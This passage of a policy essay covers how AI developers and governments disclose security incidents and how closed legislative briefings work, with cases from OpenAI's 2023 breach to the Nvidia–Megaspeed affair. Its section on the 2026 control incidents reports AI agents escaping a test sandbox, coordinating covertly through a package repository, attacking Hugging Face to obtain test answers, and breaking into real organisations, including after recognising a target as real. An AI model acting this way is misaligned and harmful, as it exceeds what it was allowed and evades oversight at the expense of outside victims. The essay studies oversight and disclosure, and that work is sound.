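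Companies seem to disclose more attacks when the law requires them to report breaches. Those incorporated in states that require them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere, though the difference is only weakly significant. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on attacks they were withholding, and did so less when state law clearly required a report. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares during the incidents described below, so the securities rule on reporting serious breaches did not apply to them. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and would come under that rule once listed.

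### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a *New York Times* article, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that executives had informed employees at a staff meeting in April 2023. The company did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

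The same two people said the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

The first reason would justify not notifying customers, but it is irrelevant to whether a rival could use the stolen designs. The second depends on who the hacker was and whom he might sell to, which the FBI was better placed to find out. The executives could have asked the FBI in confidence. In their favour, the technology looked less dangerous then. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm.

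Some employees took the theft more seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a technical safety programme, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had nothing to do with it. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the newspaper reported it. OpenAI had told its employees about the theft at a company-wide meeting, but the public did not hear of it for about fifteen months.

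### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. People in a private Discord channel about unreleased models got access the same day. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says they apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. One of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) adds that they had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity.

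Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor. Infinum's *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached*, a company blog post, says two weeks passed between the access and its disclosure. It points out that Anthropic had not said whether it warned its partners directly. Those partners included banks and operators of critical infrastructure, which would have wanted to check their own systems.

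Anthropic's risk report of 14 August described what may be the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April led the company to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had taken model weights or accessed customer data.

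The timing and the contractors match Bloomberg's story, but the method differs. If they are the same episode, Anthropic failed to detect the access on its own, responded quickly to a tip, and published its account about four months later. The public heard sooner only because the intruders wanted to show a reporter what they had done, whereas a foreign intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet.

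### The control incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the agents escaped the isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages.

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July without knowing whose models had attacked it. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the malicious commands they submitted, so they ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI later said it had concluded on 20 July that the attacking agents were probably its own. It announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, and promised to publish more after its investigation.

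OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, along with reports by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to the summary in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), the reports revealed that about 1,200 agents had used a package repository as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages in five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

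OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They examined 141,006 test runs, and by 24 July they had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. They notified the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.

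The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a real company shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

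Anthropic did not name the victims. About a month later it disclosed that it had also paused some AI training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By November it had acknowledged more such break-ins, bringing the total to four.

In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents outside its hacking tests, including the 20 visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model filed the applications on the real State Department website when it could not load a practice form, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic told the police about the tip in early October, within about two weeks of noticing it. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

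The table measures detection from when the responsible developer knew, even if a victim knew earlier.

| Incident | Kind | Occurrence to detection | Detection to telling the affected party | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of OpenAI's design details, 2023 | Cybersecurity | Unknown | Not applicable: OpenAI was the victim | At least 14 months, by the press |
| Access to Mythos, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | Unknown, at most about two weeks | Unknown whether Anthropic told its partners | Unknown, at most about two weeks, by the press |
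| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Control | 7 to 9 days | Unknown, though the victim already knew of the attack | 1 day, with a full report after 37 days |
| Anthropic's three break-ins, from April 2026 | Control | About three months for the earliest | 3 days, with one victim still out of reach | 6 days |
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | Control | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, published in October |
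| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Control | About two months | Up to about two weeks | Up to about three weeks |

### What control incidents can show about theft

The last four rows are control incidents, although Anthropic's break-ins are borderline. The company argues they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the internet connection was open and the task was to break into something.

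These cases are weak evidence of how a developer would behave after a theft. Disclosing a control incident doesn't warn an intruder or expose an informant. The developer also often has to tell an outside organisation that needs to repair its systems, and that organisation can then talk to reporters. After a theft of weights or know-how, the developer may be the only victim and can decide alone whether to tell anyone. In the one case in the table where a thief took technical secrets, OpenAI chose not to disclose the theft publicly. But that was a single decision in 2023, when frontier developers faced much less pressure to be open, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI or any other developer would do today.

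Control incidents provide more evidence about detection. Anthropic had complete records of its models' break-ins but did not look at the relevant ones for about three months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust the company to notice a misbehaving model when it missed these incidents until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search. The same doubt applies, though less directly, to whether Anthropic would notice spies, who try to leave no trace. It is less direct because Anthropic ran the tests on machines separate from its sensitive internal systems, which it presumably watches more closely.

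### Two readings of the record

On a hopeful reading, voluntary disclosure has begun to work, since one company's disclosure led to another's in nine days with no regulator involved. OpenAI identified itself within a day of concluding that its agents were responsible. Anthropic then found and published break-ins that its victims had missed. It also commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to search their own records.

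Anthropic's August risk report is probably the best evidence for this reading, because much of it concerned failures that no outsider could have found. According to The Next Web, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for eleven months on traffic from about 50,000 outside workers who rated and tested Anthropic's models. The fault also switched off logging. Anthropic searched the old transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse, and raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February. It had also published an account of Chinese state hackers misusing Claude in 2025, though it could have dealt with the matter privately.

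The other reading is that outsiders see only the incidents that someone looked for and chose to reveal. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg. He added that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking is. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly warn that they could study only incidents that had been disclosed.

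There are signs that a large share of incidents goes undisclosed. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models with internet access deliberately switched on. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one, they invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The tests differed too much from Anthropic's to compare rates, but they suggest that other developers would find incidents if they searched their records. Nearly all the detailed disclosures of 2026 came from two companies. Other developers may have had no incidents, never looked for them, or found some and kept quiet.

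Even Anthropic withheld an incident from its risk report. It had asked a Claude model with access to its internal records to review the report for omissions, and it published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted the entire incident, which was among the most informative about its models' behaviour, when it could have described it in general terms. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption, which readers can't check, that it was not silently leaving out the worst ones.

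I think OpenAI and Anthropic have generally disclosed control incidents without being required to since July 2026, but there is almost no evidence that developers do the same for theft. Public pressure after the Hugging Face attack also made openness unusually attractive, and that pressure may not last.

### Whether candour attracts more criticism than silence

The companies that disclosed incidents received most of the criticism, which did not extend to any rival that had never searched its logs. Two days after OpenAI's admission, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for "more transparency" from the company. The day after Anthropic's disclosure, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that many security specialists would see its safeguards as "sloppy". He said that an ordinary cybersecurity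 firm could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, called both companies' conduct negligent.

Most of these critics objected, reasonably, to the break-ins and the slow detection. But a company's lawyers will notice that the criticism began when the company disclosed the break-ins. Share prices fell only slightly after voluntary disclosures in 2010–2015, but this offers limited reassurance because companies may have announced only the attacks they expected to cost them little.

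A legal duty on every developer to disclose incidents would reduce this disadvantage, since companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by saying nothing. Until legislators impose one, readers can ask how hard each company looked for incidents. Anthropic published the number of runs it had searched as well as the number of break-ins it had found, and other developers could do the same even if they found none. For theft, a developer could publish when an outside firm last checked its access records for signs of copying, and what period the check covered.

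## Whether classified briefings to legislators can stand in for public disclosure

A developer whose model is stolen can often decide alone whether to tell anyone, but a government usually has to tell somebody. In many democracies, a small group of legislators may hear secret findings if they promise not to repeat them, so officials who want to keep a theft quiet can brief them instead of publishing. This keeps the informant's identity secret, but it can replace public disclosure only if the legislators learn enough to judge what officials did and can act on what they learn without telling anyone why.

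### What American law requires

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant failures. Agency heads have a similar duty, and must provide material about those activities that either committee requests for its work. They may do so with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, but the Act states that nothing in it authorises them to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. Agencies and committees usually resolve this tension by negotiating. An agency might brief members orally instead of giving them a document, or let a few of them read it in a secure room.

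The duty to brief legislators covers what American agencies do, so it applies to a spy's report that a foreign laboratory is running a stolen model, but not to a theft that a developer found in its own logs, unless an agency becomes involved.

A narrower procedure exists for covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad without acknowledging the American role. In extraordinary circumstances the President may brief only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the President has had to give the other committee members at least a general description. The law's definition of covert action excludes ordinary spying and counterintelligence, so the discovery that a foreign service has targeted an AI company would not normally qualify. An administration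 that briefs only the Gang of Eight on such a discovery is following custom, and the full committees are still legally entitled to be informed.

### What a briefed member may say and do

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but members of the House must sign an oath not to reveal classified information. In July 2003, after hearing about a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate it. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which became public more than two years later, after the *New York Times* had revealed the programme.

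The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. His colleagues could still have disciplined him, and few members have followed his example. Most members who are alarmed by what they learn in classified briefings can only hint at it. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was interpreting a surveillance law, but the public didn't find out what he meant until a leak two years later.

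The House and Senate intelligence committees can vote to publish classified information. If the President objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee used this power in 2018 to release a Republican memorandum about FBI surveillance, but the President supported the release, so it did little to test the procedure.

Suppose a committee member learns in a classified briefing that a foreign laboratory used a maintenance contractor's login to copy a model. She can question the agency, add security funding to the classified part of the intelligence budget, and draft a bill on contractors. But she can't tell most of the colleagues whose votes she needs why the bill is urgent, or ask an engineer whether the agency's account is plausible. She also can't warn the companies that still employ the contractor.

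### The British and Canadian committees

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament, marks each passage removed from its reports with three asterisks and must state whether it has left anything out. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians marks its cuts similarly, often replaces them with a summary, and must explain the extent of its revisions and the reasons for them. Readers in both countries can therefore see roughly how much is missing.

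| | American intelligence committees | British committee | Canadian committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Party leaders in each chamber | Parliament, from the Prime Minister's nominees | The government, on the Prime Minister's recommendation |
| Who decides what to publish | The committee, or the full chamber if the President objects | The Prime Minister can remove passages after consulting the committee | The Prime Minister can order cuts after consulting the chair |
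| What the executive can withhold from members | Disputed, and usually settled by negotiation | Sensitive information, if a minister decides to | Cabinet secrets, informants' identities and some active criminal investigations |

The British committee has shown that closed oversight can make an official mistake public without exposing a source. In June 2013 it published a report on BT, the country's main telephone company, which had bought network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. It revealed that civil servants had known of Huawei's interest in the contract since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, a year after BT signed it.

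The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee cannot control when its findings are published. In October 2019 it sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference. Johnson did not clear it for publication until the day after the December election. The committee then had to wait for new members to be appointed, and published the report in July 2020.

Canadian members accept more restrictions than American members do. They hold security clearances and are bound to secrecy for life. They also cannot claim parliamentary privilege if prosecutors charge them with disclosing what they learned, so a Canadian member who did what Gravel did could go to prison.

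### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee later expanded its inquiry to include nuclear espionage. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report at the end of the year, then negotiated with the Clinton administration for months over a public version, which appeared on 25 May 1999.

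The public version accused China of stealing design information on the seven most advanced American thermonuclear warheads. It claimed that the thefts had given China design information on a par with America's, and that China had more than 3,000 front companies in the United States.

The intelligence agencies were more cautious. In April 1999 they had released a short summary of their own damage assessment, which a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed. They agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But they could not tell whether China had complete design documents, or how much the spying had contributed compared with published material, contacts between scientists and China's own research. The spying had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed nuclear forces.

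In December 1999 four specialists criticised the Cox Report in a Stanford University study edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. They found the report's language inflammatory and some of its claims poorly supported. One of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, argued that having stolen information does not mean a country can build and deploy modern weapons. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked on the committee's staff, replied with a list of fifty alleged errors in the Stanford essays. Outsiders could check the disputed claims that rested on published facts, but not those that rested on classified evidence.

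In June 1999 a presidential advisory panel with access to the classified evidence gave a better assessment. The panel, led by former Republican senator Warren Rudman, confirmed that security at the weapons laboratories was dreadful, but it also complained that in the public debate "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster". Congress created a new agency to run the laboratories that October. The secret inquiry and its public version therefore helped bring about reform, even though the most alarming claims went further than the agencies' own assessment. Nine legislators from two parties had agreed on those claims in private, where no outsider could point out a mistake.

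### The prosecution of Wen Ho Lee

While officials were still arguing over the public version, the *New York Times* reported on 6 March 1999 that investigators suspected a Los Alamos scientist of passing warhead secrets to China. Two days later the Energy Department dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, and the press soon named him. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but they never charged him with espionage. He denied giving secrets to anyone.

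Lee spent nine months in jail before trial, mostly in solitary confinement. An FBI agent admitted to giving the court inaccurate testimony about Lee. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him for his detention. A Justice Department review later found that the Energy Department's original inquiry was deeply flawed and had led the FBI to concentrate on Lee too early. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his claim that officials had leaked private information about him.

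Lee was at fault for copying sensitive files onto unsecured computers and portable tapes, but the public suspected him of something much worse, on evidence that no one, including him, could examine openly. An engineer at an AI company would be in the same position if a classified briefing about a stolen model leaked with his name in it.

### Canada's unnamed politicians

Leaving out names protects individuals, but it can spread suspicion to everyone who fits the description. In June 2024, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians published a redacted report on foreign interference. The committee had seen intelligence that some parliamentarians were "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to influence Canadian politics. The report didn't name them, and for months voters could not tell whether their representative was among them.

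Letting several party leaders read the secret version didn't settle the matter. Elizabeth May of the Greens said after reading it that she was greatly relieved and had found no list of disloyal members of Parliament. Two days later Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats, who had read the same report, said he was more alarmed than before. Neither could quote the passages that would show who was right. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused to apply for the clearance he needed to read it, arguing that the secrecy rules would stop him from criticising the government.

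Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who was already leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, examined the allegations. In January 2025 she reported that she had found no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament conspiring with foreign states, but that some politicians had shown poor judgement or had worrying contacts. She also found inaccuracies in the committee's report, and thought the intelligence was less clear-cut than the public had concluded from it. She kept the details of individual cases secret because the people concerned could not properly respond to them in public.

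The committee's members came from different parties and had security clearances and staff, but they published a more alarming account than the one a judge gave after examining the intelligence further. A finding based on secret intelligence needs more checking when the accused can't respond to it, and a committee that publishes such a finding should make clear how uncertain the intelligence is.

### Megaspeed and the missing warning

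An important recent test of closed oversight in AI concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia's chips, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents the computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. ABP Live's *Donald Trump Was Told Of Alleged Chinese Spy's Link To Nvidia Chief*, a summary of the first *New York Times* investigation, cites trade records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion in AI equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. In late 2024 a Commerce Department official visited the Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which suggested that someone might be about to move it elsewhere. Megaspeed denies breaking export controls.

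Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

American agencies had intercepted communications of Alice Huang, then a senior Megaspeed executive, who had a close personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang seen as target of Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, 29 October 2026) reported that officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Its sources said the White House had learned this about a year earlier. *Rubio Navigates Nvidia Scandal as Both China Hawk and Trump Loyalist*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, instead dates the discovery of her link to Chinese intelligence to early 2026.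 If the earlier date is right, officials had a few more months to warn Nvidia.

By most accounts, White House officials never gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that officials considered one and decided against it. Some regarded the relationship as a business matter, and others saw no clear evidence of wrongdoing by either person. A warning might also have reached Alice Huang and ended the surveillance, which could have been a better reason not to brief him, but the *New York Times* could not establish whether this affected the decision. The White House declined to comment.

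Nvidia appears to have taken the silence as reassurance. Its spokesman told the newspaper that the company was confident the government would tell it if anyone posed a threat to American industry. A company that expects a warning may relax its own checks when none comes, so officials who stay silent should consider what the company will infer.

Jensen Huang and China reject the main accusations. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, did not believe she was an intelligence asset, and received no defensive briefing about her. China denies that she is a spy. She did not respond to the *New York Times*, and Megaspeed says she left the company last year.

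### What Congress learned, and when

In the spring of 2026, Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, prepared a classified memo on the intelligence about Alice Huang. The memo went to the Vice President, several cabinet members and the heads of the intelligence agencies, and Rubio briefed President Trump. No public account mentions a briefing for Congress before the press reports.

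On 5 November three House chairmen, relying on "recent reports", asked Jensen Huang to brief their committees behind closed doors, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The L.A. Times' *Lawmakers briefed on Nvidia affair as security concerns mount* (2026) reports that the Gang of Eight had received a briefing by 9 November. That briefing may have been arranged for something else, because the Hindustan Times' *Democrats demand answers on Trump’s AI policy* reports that leaders planned to raise the case at an intelligence briefing already scheduled on Iran. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said afterwards that they would need a full briefing on Nvidia.

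Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, attended the briefing but still had basic questions afterward. According to United Daily News, he told Politico that he had not seen the memo, and that neither the Director of National Intelligence nor the CIA director could tell him whether the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation. Asked on television how certain the agencies were about Alice Huang, he replied, "I don't think that we know", according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He could say publicly what he did not know, but secrecy rules prevented him from discussing the related evidence.

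Senators first tried to protect the evidence. In a letter of 11 November, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the White House and the departments of State and Commerce to preserve their records, including the memo and any discussion of whether to warn Nvidia's leaders. It also asked them to confirm within six days that they had issued orders to do so. Such orders forbid officials to destroy records but don't require them to show the records to anyone.

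### The briefing of 24 November

On 24 November, officials from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed staff of the two intelligence committees and of congressional leaders for two hours. Their account was much more cautious than the early press reports. In early November, Barnes, Mickle and colleagues had reported in *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang* that the memo cited intelligence identifying the woman as a spy for China's Ministry of State Security. People briefed on that intelligence said the ministry had recruited her to collect information on Huang.

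According to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, the briefers said there was no indication so far that the ministry had given her that task, or that she had passed it anything of significant value. They said she had been in contact with one of its officers since at least the spring of 2025. The ministry had sought information from her and may have been watching her too. Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, adds that some officials would call her a spy if she had passed on any information. Others considered her links circumstantial, since Chinese business leaders often have to stay in contact with the security services.

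Both committees had asked for the memo. The agencies did not provide it at the briefing, which the *Wall Street Journal* described as a broad overview.

The change in tone has several possible explanations. The memo may have overstated the intelligence, or the reporters' sources may have overstated the memo. Analysts may have learned more since the spring. Or the briefers may have softened their account the day after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang at the President's urging. Michael Allen, a former staff director of the House committee, gave a more innocent explanation to Drozdiak and Birnbaum for *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*, saying that the agencies have become more careful since the Iraq war about how they label what they know. A committee could probably rule out some of these explanations by comparing the memo with the underlying intercepts,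 but if it hears only a summary, it has to trust the people who wrote it.

The administration had been more forthcoming with Nvidia. According to CBS News, officials assured the company before the reinstatement that Jensen Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation. L.A. Times' *Nvidia scandal places Trump’s inner circle under bipartisan scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Attorney General had also told Trump that investigators had found no evidence of harm to national security, and that Trump repeated this to the board. The board heard this while the committees were still asking for the document that had prompted the alarm. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected that an investigation is usually complete before anyone is cleared.

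### Closed interviews and a public hearing

On 1 December four House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than eleven hours. The Intelligence Committee was supposed to take part, but its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, withdrew it the day before. He told Punchbowl News that he would be "deeply concerned" if a member suggested knowledge of classified information in an unclassified setting. His worry was reasonable, since a question can reveal what the questioner has read. But his decision kept the members who knew most about the intelligence from questioning Huang, and left the job to others who may not have had the secret evidence needed to check his answers. Himes said the decision might delay "getting to the truth", and Ann Wagner, a Republican on the committee, called it "disgraceful".

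Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified privately the next day, so the public could not compare his account with that of his chief executive, Jensen Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang.

At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. According to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), he testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its boxes, and that Teter had then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. He also said that Nvidia was still investigating and had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China.

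None of this required an intercept, and neither did the trade records or the Commerce official's visit to Malaysia. On 23 November the department was able to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, without publishing anything about Alice Huang. Singh reports in *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had suspected her for a year without listing Megaspeed or warning Nvidia. The suspected chip diversion and the intelligence about her contacts were separate findings, so officials could have acted publicly on the diversion much earlier and shared the intelligence only with the committees.

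The press reports also did harm. They revealed an ongoing operation and applied the word "spy" to a named woman, based on claims that the agencies later stated far more cautiously. Full briefings for the committees in the spring might have made a leak less likely, though nobody can show that they would have prevented one.

### When the executive controls the documents

A closed briefing can replace public disclosure of an informant's name or the text of an intercept, because the public has little use for either and legislators can judge whether the evidence is sound. It cannot warn companies or let outside experts find mistakes. Legislators can use it to hold officials to account only if they can read the original documents, because officials choose what to include in a spoken summary, as they do in other partial releases.

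Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but an administration can delay complying for years. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021. A dispute over the memo could be complicated because Rubio is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser. The law requiring agencies to give the committees material on intelligence activities may apply to the State Department, which has an intelligence office. But presidents regularly claim that a National Security Adviser's advice is privileged.

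The party that controls Congress also affects how hard committees investigate. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised wider investigations. The L.A. Times reports that in November the White House counsel warned the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee that his inquiries could amount to "criminality". Republicans have pressed the administration too. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

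Congress could follow the example of the British and Canadian committees, which tell readers when material is missing. An American intelligence committee could regularly publish how many documents it had requested, how many it had received, and how long each refusal had lasted. It would not need to describe the documents' contents, and it could withhold the figures if they would expose an operation. The public could then learn that oversight had stalled without relying on anonymous sources.

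The House Intelligence Committee plans to question Jensen Huang in a classified hearing, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee*. He can tell its members what he discussed with Alice Huang, but they will need the administration's files to learn what the government knew about her and why it chose not to warn him.

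## A procedure for deciding a single case

Governments have procedures for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw, warn someone of an attack or name a hacker, and listed companies have rules on when to tell investors about a breach. Parts of these procedures and rules would work for a stolen AI model, although nobody designed them for that.

### Revealing a software flaw

When an American agency finds a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (United States Government, 2017) sets out how to choose. The default is to disclose the flaw unless the government has an overriding interest in using it.

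An agency that finds a software flaw first notifies a secretariat at the National Security Agency, which tells the other member agencies within one business day. Those agencies have five business days to object to the finder's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If any object, specialists from the agencies that disagree have seven more business days to discuss it. If they can't agree, an interagency board decides by consensus or majority vote. A White House official chairs the board, which meets monthly and includes the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the intelligence agencies. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and what intelligence the flaw could yield. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reconsiders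 each flaw that remains secret every year.

For a stolen model, the most useful features are the short deadlines and the votes given to departments that represent possible victims. But a monthly meeting is too slow when a cloud company may be renting chips to the thief. The annual review is also weak, because the flaw stays secret unless the board changes its mind, and outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens. A public count for the 2023 fiscal year includes the 39 flaws the government disclosed, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but not the number it kept secret.

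### Telling investors

A company listed in the United States must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. It must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the incident, but it may leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

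The Attorney General can postpone the report. Under its guidelines on these delays, the Department of Justice (2023) considers whether the announcement would endanger national security or public safety, which is less common than danger from the incident itself. The first delay can last up to 30 days, the second up to 30 more and the third up to 60. Each needs a new written finding, and after the third delay only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can grant more time. A delay can also cover only part of the report, so a company might announce when an incident happened but not what the intruder reached.

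One listed ground is that an announcement would risk revealing a confidential source. The department considers that risk higher if the company learned of the incident only because the government told it. Requests go through the FBI, which rejects requests from companies that did not report the incident immediately after finding it material, according to Baker Botts' *FBI and DOJ Issue Guidance to Companies on Requesting Reporting Delays* (2023).

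The department doesn't seem to publish how often it grants delays. Ervine (2024), in *Cybersecurity*, relays the responsible official's statement that it had done so "on a number of occasions" in roughly the first six months. In one of the two public cases, AT&T learned in April 2024 that somebody claimed to have copied its call logs, and it reported the theft 12 weeks later. Friedman (2024), in *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval*, attributes the delay to national security concerns. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted only 15 companies that had filed a mandatory report since April 2024, so even a few delays would affect a noticeable share of reports.

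The other case is the closest precedent for a stolen model. F5, an American company whose products manage and protect network traffic, discovered an intruder on 9 August 2025, according to CyberScoop. F5 said in its filing that the Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September. It announced the breach on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. According to Sophos' *F5 network compromised*, the thief took source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told other federal agencies to install fixes for the main products by 22 October, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2025). Customers therefore learned of the danger when they could act on it. F5 blamed a state it did not name, and others attributed the attack to a group based in China.

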